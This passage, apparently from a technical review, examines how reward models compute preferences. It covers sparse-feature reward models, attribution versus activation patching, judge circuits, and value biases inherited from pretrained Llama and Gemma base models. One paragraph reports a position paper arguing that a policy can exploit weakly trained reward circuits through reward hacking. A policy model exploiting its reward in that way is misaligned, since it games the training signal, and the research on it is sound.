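SARM gets more abstract features because it takes them from the middle of the network. Zhang and colleagues, who published the design at AAAI in March 2026, first train an autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, about a billion tokens. They use only the last token of each sentence, as in the safety study. They then put the encoder into the shortened model described above and train that model on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. This training changes the reward head and the layers beneath the encoder but keeps the encoder fixed.

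The version made from Llama 8B has 4.3 billion parameters and scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork's ordinary reward model, with 7.5 billion parameters, scores 71.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scores 72.3. The model evidently still performs well with half of the layers discarded. With a smaller Llama model of 28 layers, the score was 36.2 with the encoder at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14. Moving the encoder deeper improved the score little, to 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28.

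The reward head makes the sign of each feature's effect easy to check:

| GPT-4o's label for the feature | Reward weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The signs are plausible, but the labels fit the features only loosely. The "ethical" feature is also active on a polite invitation to ask more questions, and the "derogatory" feature is also active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both the calculations feature and a feature for general advice.

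### Whether a feature keeps its meaning when the layers beneath it change

Fixing SARM's encoder doesn't fix what its features respond to. Before the selection of the largest values, the strength of feature i is

zᵢ = eᵢ·(h − c)

where eᵢ is the feature's row of the encoder and c is a constant vector. Both stay the same during reward training, but h comes from layers that the training changes. The loss can fall because the reward weight changes, or because the lower layers learn to produce a larger component along eᵢ in responses that people prefer.

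Suppose a feature for arithmetic has a reward weight of 0.4 and a strength of 2.0 on the chosen response and 1.5 on the rejected one. It adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the difference between their scores. If training the lower layers changes the strengths to 5.0 and 0.5, the feature adds 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. The encoder and the reward weight have not changed, but the feature may now track whatever people liked about the chosen response.

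A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the lower layers can adapt in this way. They replaced the trained encoder with a random linear layer of the same size, whose outputs initially meant nothing, and the reward model still scored 68.4. They don't say whether this layer also stayed fixed, so it may have adapted too. The trained encoder scored 5.2 points higher, which suggests that the language model's features help. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of sentence endings gave an intermediate score of 71.5. None of these scores shows that a particular feature kept its meaning.

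The labels can't show whether the features changed either, because GPT-4o wrote them from text that activated the features in the finished reward model. They therefore describe what the features respond to after reward training. Zhang and colleagues could test for a change by running the original Llama model and SARM on the same responses, applying the same encoder to both, and correlating each feature's activation strengths across the two models.

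Galichin and colleagues made a comparison of this kind between base and chat models. They looked at tokens where the two models' activations pointed in clearly different directions (cosine similarity below 0.9), which were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the depth. The base model's dictionary still described the chat model's activations fairly well. Its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was.

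However, the active features often differed between the two models. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old set of features but changes when they are active. Some of this drift may be trivial, because a small change in an activation can swap features near the cut-off. They don't compare it with the drift that random changes of the same size would cause.

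A dictionary can therefore still reconstruct activations well after individual features have become active on very different text. Good reconstruction in a reward model does not by itself show that the base model's feature labels still apply. A label is less likely to have stopped fitting for a layer-0 feature tied to double asterisks than for a mid-layer feature labelled "ethical considerations".

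### Leaving the language model unchanged

SparseRM avoids this kind of drift because preference training never changes the network. Liu, Li and colleagues run an instruction-tuned Gemma or Llama model on each response and take the activation at the last token. They compare how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected responses, then select the 128 features most skewed toward preferred responses and the 128 most skewed toward rejected ones.

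Next they compute the dot product of the activation with each of the 256 selected directions. A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns these numbers into a score. For the two safety datasets it learns from only 1,000 pairs. Its loss is

max(0, γ − (s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The loss is zero once the preferred response leads by at least the margin γ.

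The dot product with a feature's direction differs from the feature's strength, which is zero on most text. The dot product is almost never exactly zero, and it can pick up other features with similar directions. A label such as "joking", which GPT-4o or a person wrote to describe the feature when it is active, may therefore describe the dot product poorly.

Liu, Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to compare several inputs to the small network. They report percentage accuracy on two safety datasets and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

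| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Dot products with the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The high accuracy shows that an instruction-tuned model already contains enough information to predict these preferences before it becomes a reward model. It is much weaker evidence that the particular features matter. Replacing the selected directions with random ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, and using the whole activation worked at least as well as using the selected directions. A few hundred random projections preserve much of the information about how two activations differ, so a small network can learn from them too.

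Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the selected directions help more on new kinds of text. They had Gemma write a good and a bad answer to each question, discarded the pairs that the reward model ranked in the wrong order, and trained Gemma on the rest by direct preference optimisation. On SafeRLHF, the trained policy favoured the better response in 79.9 per cent of pairs with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7 per cent with a filter based on the whole activation, and 78.1 per cent with no filter. On Red-Teaming, the figures were 60.4, 59.5 and 58.9 per cent. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so SparseRM's lead over the whole-activation filter could be due to chance.

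The selected features look relevant. Four of the top ten for TruthfulQA have labels connected with judging a statement: conclusions, negation or disagreement, joking, and untrue remarks. The network had no reward training, so such features evidently can form without it, as the reuse view predicts. They could still come from instruction tuning. The dictionary for Gemma 2 9B came from the instruction-tuned model. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B came from the base models, but the activations came from the instruction-tuned versions. Running the same test on the base models' activations would show how much of this information comes from pretraining.

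## Where in the network the reward is computed

The studies described so far look for features at chosen layers but do not trace how a score builds up through the whole network. Circuit methods do this for language models, but most assume that the output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In April 2026 Nadaf adapted several of these methods to reward models, which output a single score, as part of reward-lens, the library that also computes reward weights.

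### Projection, attribution and patching with a single score

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies a language model's intermediate activation by the output matrix to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Nadaf replaces the matrix with the reward head. After layer ℓ the provisional score is

r(ℓ) = w·h(ℓ) + b

where h(ℓ) is the last token's residual stream after that layer. Subtracting the rejected response's provisional score from the chosen one's gives the preference at that depth. Nadaf records the first layer at which this difference reaches half of its final value. If it is 0.4 after layer 10, 1.0 after layer 20, 3.2 after layer 28 and 6.0 at the end, it first passes 3.0 somewhere between layers 20 and 28.

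Component attribution splits the score by its source instead of by depth. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is too:

r = w·h₀ + (w·a₀ + w·m₀) + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + b

where h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP at the last token. A model with 32 layers has 64 such components plus the embedding. The arithmetic is the same as for reward weights, with layers in place of features.

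To patch a component, Nadaf runs the model on the chosen response, replaces that component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measures the change in the score.

On one A100 graphics processor, projection takes about 5 seconds per pair, attribution about 10 seconds, and patching all 64 components about 30 minutes. Nadaf therefore ran projection and attribution on about 695 RewardBench pairs for each of two reward models, but patched only one pair per category.

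### The depth at which a preference appears

Both models have 32 layers. One is version 0.2 of Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The other, ArmoRM, is based on Llama 3 8B. It scores each response on 19 objectives, and a small network combines those scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The table gives depths as fractions of the network, averaged over pairs.

| Kind of preference | Skywork depth | Skywork final difference | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final difference |
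|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half of the preference is present only after about 29 of the 32 layers, for every kind of preference. ArmoRM reaches the halfway point earlier, and the depth at which it does so varies much more between pairs, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives.

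The measurement could also explain the differences in depth. Nadaf projects ArmoRM's activations onto the plain average of the 19 objectives because the real weights change with every prompt, so these figures describe an approximation to its score. When the final difference is tiny, a temporary fluctuation in an early layer can also exceed half of it. ArmoRM's four depths increase with the size of the final difference, from 0.64 for the smallest difference to 0.78 for the largest. Four points are weak evidence, but small final differences would produce this pattern even if all the preferences formed at the same depth.

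Despite Skywork's late figure, its first 29 layers may already use directions other than w to represent which response is better, with the last layers only moving that information into w, the direction that determines the score. SARM, for instance, scores responses well with only the lower half of a Llama model, although its training also changed that half. Residual stream vectors also grow with depth, which would tend to make differences along almost any direction largest near the end. Nadaf reports that including the final normalisation at every layer makes no practical difference to the depths, but gives no figures. Measuring the same depth along random directions would show how much of the 0.90 is specific to the reward.

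### Attribution points to the last MLPs

The last MLP, in layer 31 (counting from 0), was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, in both models. Ten components picked at random would include it in about 31 pairs. In Skywork, the MLPs in layers 28 to 30 were among the top ten nearly as often. ArmoRM's contributions were more spread out, and for safety its second most frequent component was the MLP in layer 12.

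Nadaf also compared the ten leading components across the four kinds of preference. Any two of Skywork's lists shared nine or ten components, while any two of ArmoRM's shared six to eight. This overlap is not enough to support Nadaf's description of Skywork as using the same circuits for every kind of preference, because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and safety and helpfulness could depend on entirely different neurons in the same layer.

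The two models' curves of preference against depth also correlate at 0.81 to 0.85 on a single example pair. Any two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end would correlate, so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Late-layer dominance does not by itself establish late divergence, the view that reward training rebuilds the later layers. Attribution measures only a component's direct path to the score, and late layers have large direct effects in ordinary language models too. Showing that reward training changed anything would require the same measurement on the Llama model that Skywork was trained from.

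### Patching points somewhere else

On the helpfulness pair that Nadaf patched in Skywork, the two methods produced entirely different lists, in units of reward:

| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31: 5.60 | MLP, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30: 1.90 | MLP, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. On the correctness pair, patching attention in layers 11, 9 and 14 had the largest effects.

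To compare the methods over all 64 components, Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
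| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three that are statistically significant. Nadaf's web page for the library describes the correlations as "never positive", but two of ArmoRM's are positive. The significance tests treat the 64 components of one pair as the sample, so they cannot show whether another pair would give the same result.

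Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but cannot replace patching as evidence of cause. The paper suggests that the two methods disagree because of redundancy. When a late MLP's output changes, parallel paths compensate, but later layers cannot make up for damage to an early layer. Nadaf adds that the methods disagree more in reward models than in language models, plausibly because an output that is a single number leaves more room for compensation.

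### Why redundancy cannot explain the last MLP

Only a normalisation step and the reward head follow the last MLP, so no later component could compensate for the patch. If the patch reaches the last token, the score must change by about the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses' scores, apart from the effect of normalisation.

Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that projection and intervention agree closely at the last layer. Nadaf derived six directions from contrasting examples of concepts such as agreement, formality and hedging, added varying amounts of each to Skywork's last-layer activation and measured the score. The agreement direction has a cosine similarity of 0.340 with w and raised the score by 1.002 per unit. The hedging direction has a cosine similarity of 0.245 and raised the score by 0.711 per unit. For all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8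 and 3.0 times the cosine. The straight lines that Nadaf presents as causal evidence therefore come from the same arithmetic as the projection, as expected when only normalisation could still alter the result.

Patching the last MLP should have agreed with attribution in the same way, but it didn't. The likely reason depends on what the 5.60 measures. The library can report either a component's raw contribution or the difference between its contributions to the two responses, and Nadaf does not specify which was used. If 5.60 is the raw contribution, the last MLP may have added about that much to both scores, so swapping its output on one response for its output on the other changed little. Attribution would then have ranked the MLP highly for a contribution that did not affect the preference.

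If 5.60 is the difference, the patch probably missed the last token. Chosen and rejected responses usually differ in length, and the library copies activations only up to the end of the shorter text. Suppose the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one 90. The patch replaces the activations on the first 90 tokens but not on the last 30, which include the token from which the reward head computes the score. A patch to the last MLP then has no effect, because no later attention layer can carry the change to the last token. A patch to the MLP in layer 30 can reach the last token through only one attention layer. Late components would seem unimportant because the patch stopped before the last token.

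Early patches have the opposite problem. Patching the first MLP replaces much of what the model has computed about each word of the response, though not the prompt's activations, which are the same in both runs. The new values come from the word at the same position in the other response, but the original word's embedding stays in the residual stream, so later layers get a mixture of two texts. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times Skywork's average final difference on helpfulness pairs. A patch that only passed on what made the rejected response worse would normally move the score by no more than the difference between the two responses, so this patch more likely pushed the model into a state that neither response produces.

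Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing how the input is corrupted, or how the effect is measured, could lead to very different results. Nadaf's library includes a check for patched activations far outside the normal range, but the accompanying paper reports no results from it.

### The missing comparison with a language model

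Nadaf did not run the same test on a language model, so the claim that the disagreement is sharper in reward models has no support yet. *The Hydra Effect* makes a similar comparison in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Its measure of direct effect corresponds to attribution, and it measures total effect by ablation. The two correlated poorly except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, much as in Skywork.

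The two studies differ on the late layers. In the language model, the direct effect of a very late layer was close to its total effect, because little remained downstream to respond. In Skywork, the late MLPs had large attributions but almost no patching effect. This part of Nadaf's result looks most like an artifact of the patching procedure. The study of factual recall measured effects at the final token, which avoids the problem with unequal lengths.

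A direct comparison would need pairs of equal length, with the last token patched separately from the earlier ones. The same pairs could then go through the instruction-tuned Llama model that Skywork was built on, using the difference in probability between two answer tokens as the output.

### Separating the token from the layer

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, came close to this design with two judge models. A judge model writes a rating as a token, here from 1 to 5, so it is closer to a policy than to a reward model with a reward head. Themis comes from Llama 3 8B and Prometheus from Mistral 7B. GPT-4o inserted one error into each of a set of news summaries, such as a wrong name, number or verb tense, and recorded which tokens it had changed. The researchers then restored activations from the correct summary during a run on the faulty one and computed

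effect = (patched − faulty) / (correct − faulty)

where each term is the model's output in that run, so 1 means full recovery.

When they restored a short stretch of text beginning at the error, the MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 0 to 5. When they restored only the last token, attention in layers 13 to 15 had the largest effect, followed by MLPs in later layers. In Themis, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31. The early MLPs registered the error where it occurred, attention carried the information to the last token, and the late MLPs turned it into a rating. Nadaf's two lists may describe the beginning and end of a similar process.

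The direction of the last MLP's effect varies between models. In Prometheus, restoring it moved the rating in the wrong direction, as if it partly offset the output of earlier layers.

Vasava and Jiang also ran the tests on base Llama 3 8B, a control that reward model studies lack. At the last token, the average effect of MLPs above layer 15 was 0.131 in the base model and 0.125 in Themis. Below layer 15, it was 0.056 in the base model and 0.010 in Themis. The rating formed at layer 28 in the base model and at layer 26 in Themis. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the effect of early MLPs at the last token and made the rating form two layers earlier, but late MLPs already had the larger effect in the base model, and the rating already formed in the late layers.

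This fits reuse better than late divergence, with some reservations. Equal average effects do not prove that the late MLPs compute the same thing. The analysis covers only pairs in which adding the error changed the summary's rating, about 39 per cent of pairs in the base model and many more in Themis. Because a judge must still predict tokens, its training also leaves the later layers less free to change than reward training would.

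### Connections between components and between features

Attribution and patching rank components but don't show how they connect. In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) proposes finding the circuits that reward models use for rare kinds of preference. Liu suggests that these circuits get little training and so make unreliable predictions, which a policy can exploit for reward hacking. The work is a position paper without experiments.

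Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced connections between components in five instruction-tuned models that act as judges, in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The tasks included grammar, sentence similarity and the preference pairs in RewardBench. They ranked each link by multiplying the change in the sender's output between two prompts by the slope of the expected rating with respect to the receiver's input. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens, which removes the main difficulty in Nadaf's patches. They then restored the highest-ranked links and measured how much of the rating difference returned.

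In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 links gave nearly full recovery, while random links gave almost none. Five links were enough for Gemma 3 27B on RewardBench, but recovery stayed near zero for Gemma 3 12B on the same task. Attribution can therefore predict the results of interventions quite well when it uses slopes, which include indirect paths through later layers. Nadaf's negative result applies only to direct contributions.

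Feldhus and colleagues also compared the circuit for giving a rating with the one for answering yes or no about the same text. The circuits had components in common in the middle and late layers, which the researchers interpret as a common evaluator, followed by separate components for each answer format. They tested this by copying the shared components' activations from a prompt with a five-star rating into a yes-or-no prompt. On RewardBench, this changed the answer to "yes" in every pair for Qwen2.5 7B, but in only 22 per cent of a small set of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. A common evaluator is therefore well supported in the Qwen model but much less so in Llama, the family from which most reward models in this field come.

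If instruction-tuned models contain such an evaluator, reward training could simply connect it to the reward head. Skywork trained its reward model from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that Feldhus and colleagues analysed, so researchers could run the same tracing on both models and compare the components, but nobody has reported doing so.

All of these circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs. The reward-lens library includes code for training a TopK autoencoder and splitting the score into features, but Nadaf had not run that analysis and lists it as the next priority. The analysis would show whether a few features carry most of the reward weight and how many are needed to explain most of the variation in scores.

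No published study seems to have traced connections between sparse features in a reward model, so component-level results are the best available. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that would suit the task. It builds graphs of the features that lead to the score of a linear probe, a direction trained to detect a concept such as toxicity. The method suits reward models because a reward head's output, like the probe's score, is a dot product with the residual stream. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct what an MLP adds to the stream instead of the stream itself. A full graph would need good dictionaries throughout the reward model, including the later layers where SteerRM's borrowed dictionaries did badly.

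One of their experiments helps show whether scoring and writing use the same features. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features found only in the graph for the toxicity score lowered that score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Ablating those found only in the token graph changed that token every time but shifted the probe's score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the score graph lowered the score by less than a third and changed the token in a quarter of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating them had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

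A single network can thus recognise a property of a text largely through features that do not determine its next word. But the two graphs also shared many features, and removing these from Gemma's toxicity graphs lowered the probe's score by 66 points and changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases. The features of a reward model and a policy could partly overlap in the same way, but a toxicity probe is not a reward head, and a single next token is only a small part of what a policy writes.

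## Whether a reward model's preferences come from pretraining or from preference data

A reward model can favour a kind of response because its base model already favoured it, or because labellers preferred it. The source matters when comparing the reward model with a policy. Developers usually start both from the same fine-tuned language model, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. If that model already favoured bold text, the reward model may score bold text highly and the policy may write a lot of it, even if the policy learned nothing about bold text from the score. If the preference came from the labellers, the policy could only have learned it from the score or from the same labels.

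Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and preference data by training different base models on the same preferences, or by training the same base model on different preferences.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the complete response. Six of the models were built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked the tokens.

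The follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measures this difference with word lists compiled by psychologists. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded the median rank of each list.

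On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. The reversal is important because a model that simply scored certain words highly would do so for both questions. The average difference was about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

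The difference is relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, and the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

A second set of word lists covered five moral concepts. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The order stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those results may reflect which words a model scores highly whatever the question.

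These ten models are also far from independent, because three came from one group of developers and others are further-trained versions of Skywork's reward models. Controlled training runs are therefore better evidence.

### The same preference data on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. One pair of runs used about 77,000 preferences from Skywork. Other runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary again.

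In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then persisted. Training moved the models towards each other, with the Gemma-based model raising its scores for agency words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raising its scores for communion words like "families". Switching to the other data source made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. The researchers plot the remaining gaps without giving effect sizes, so the reduction can't be compared directly with the original 0.40.

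More data may not steadily reduce the difference. In the Skywork runs, the ranks settled about a third of the way through training, after each model had processed roughly 51,000 pairs. They changed little over the remaining 26,000 pairs and a second pass through the full dataset. If the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, that could partly explain why the later data had little effect.

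Two exceptions suggest that some inherited differences last longer. A reward model made from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 pairs. The reward models described earlier whose training preserves the ability to generate text also differed strikingly by base model after more than 630,000 pairs. Preserving that ability may also preserve the base model's leanings, but nobody has tested this separately.

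The differences may be less durable than the controlled runs suggest. Those runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and training all the weights might erase more of the differences. Preference datasets also seldom ask for the greatest thing in one word, so training does little to constrain the rewards for such responses. The base model's leanings could survive there even if labellers' choices had overridden them on ordinary questions. Movva and colleagues also doubt whether the one-word results extend to natural prompts. Searches for high-scoring responses of two and nine tokens showed the same qualitative pattern, but they used the same sort of question.

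To find where the difference began, Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models assign to 82 of the nouns. Llama and Gemma showed the same split between agency and communion both before and after instruction tuning, so the split predates any preference training by Meta or Google.

### Deriving a reward from two language models

A word's probability in a language model is a different quantity from its score in a reward model. The penalised objective described earlier provides a way to convert one into the other. Written out for a single prompt, it is

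J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where each sum runs over all responses y. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z turns these terms into a probability distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

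J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, the solution given earlier without its derivation. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

If training reached the optimum, the log-probability ratio therefore recovers the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The algebra also works for any two language models that give the same responses non-zero probability. There is always a reward, called an implicit reward, for which the second model would be the best policy trained from the first, even if neither was trained from the other.

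In an invented example with only two possible responses and β at 0.1, the calculation looks like this:

| | "Love" | "Freedom" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the first model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability in the second model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Implicit reward | −0.047 | +0.092 |

With β at 0.1, the gap in reward is 0.139. This corresponds to a fourfold increase in the odds, from 1 to 4 to even, since exp(0.139/0.1) is 4. The implicit reward is higher for "Freedom", even though the second model is equally likely to give either answer, because the reward measures the change from the first model. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of β, which can't be determined from the probabilities. With β at 1, the gap would be 1.39.

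Suppose a developer makes both a policy and a reward model from the first model, and the reward model scores "Love" 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of "Love" by about 2.7, which raises its probability from 80 to 92 per cent. If the reward model scored the answers equally, the probability would stay at 80 per cent. The base model's leaning can thus affect the policy twice, through the starting probabilities and through the score.

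The log-probability ratio removes the first effect, and the IR3 method uses it to study the reward behind a trained policy. But the ratio cannot show whether the reward model's preference for "Love" came from labellers or from the base model.

### Comparing Llama and Gemma through the implicit reward

In real vocabularies, the plain ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would write. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100 million, the log ratio is 9.2, far more than for any plausible answer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues therefore weight it by the average of the two probabilities, p in the first model and q in the second:

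weighted score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, those words had the ten highest weighted scores.

In the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,500 tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The double asterisk that opens bold text had the lowest, at −0.51, so the largest difference in Gemma's favour was in formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

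The weighting makes the list readable, but the weighted scores are better understood as a ranking of where the two models' answers differ most. They are no longer the reward from the derivation, so putting them into the formula for the best policy would not turn Gemma into Llama.

The match between these rankings and the trained reward models is good evidence that reward models inherit leanings, but it doesn't show how. A reward model no longer has the matrix that produces word probabilities, so whatever it inherits must come through the earlier layers. Nobody has yet traced the features that carry it, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues describe this as a task for interpretability research.

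### Why an implicit reward may depend on other cues

A policy and a reward model can start from the same network and learn from the same labels, yet judge responses by different cues. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards of language models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both from the same six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preferences and loss. The ordinary reward models usually ranked paraphrased or translated test responses more accurately, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code.

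Their analysis of the training explains the difference. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the last hidden activation, so raising the score of one response also tends to raise the scores of others with similar activations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens in the response, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

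Razin and colleagues also show that a language model can judge responses that it cannot write. They trained Pythia-1B to tell Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start) from other routes. Its implicit reward was right on 99.3 per cent of test pairs, but the model never generated a correct route. They prove that a model can score correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin δ without becoming more than exp(δ/β) times as likely to write a correct one. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If a correct response starts with a probability of one in a trillion, the model will still almost never write it after an increase of that size.

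These results are about behaviour, and the study doesn't compare internal features. But they weaken any inference that a policy and a reward model use the same features because they share an origin. Even if both models inherit the same features, their two kinds of output may depend on different ones.

### Features of the preference data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* looks for features in the preference data itself. Movva and colleagues use a separate OpenAI model to convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning. They subtract one embedding from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active on each pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of that feature and negative if the second does.

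OpenAI's GPT-5 labels each feature from examples, and a smaller version checks whether the label predicts the feature's strength on other pairs. A regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

The seven datasets are LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table shows some of the features.

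| Dataset | The response... | Change in win rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
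| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The HH-RLHF result for uncertainty may partly explain why the GPT-J model penalised "I don't know" more than simple counts of the phrase would justify. The labellers disliked evasive answers however they were worded. The sustainability result shows why the features need checking against examples. Movva and colleagues found that the responses often brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

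To measure how much the features capture, the researchers used them to predict the labellers' choices and calculated the AUC. This is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which it lost, so guessing gives 0.5. The sparse features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model made from Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.766. By the researchers' calculation, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84 per cent of the full embeddings' improvement. These shares apply mainly to matters of taste, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers.

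About 20 of the autoencoder's 32 features had reliable labels, compared with 13 of the embedding's most variable entries and 5 of the principal components. In Community Alignment, where some labellers explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random inactive features.

### Changing the preferences on one base model

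A feature that predicts labellers' choices may not affect a reward model trained on those choices, so Movva and colleagues tested the refusal feature in LMArena, where users tended to vote for a harmful answer over a refusal. A reward model trained from Llama 3.2 3B on the original votes was right on 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised accuracy to 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss on the other parts of the test.

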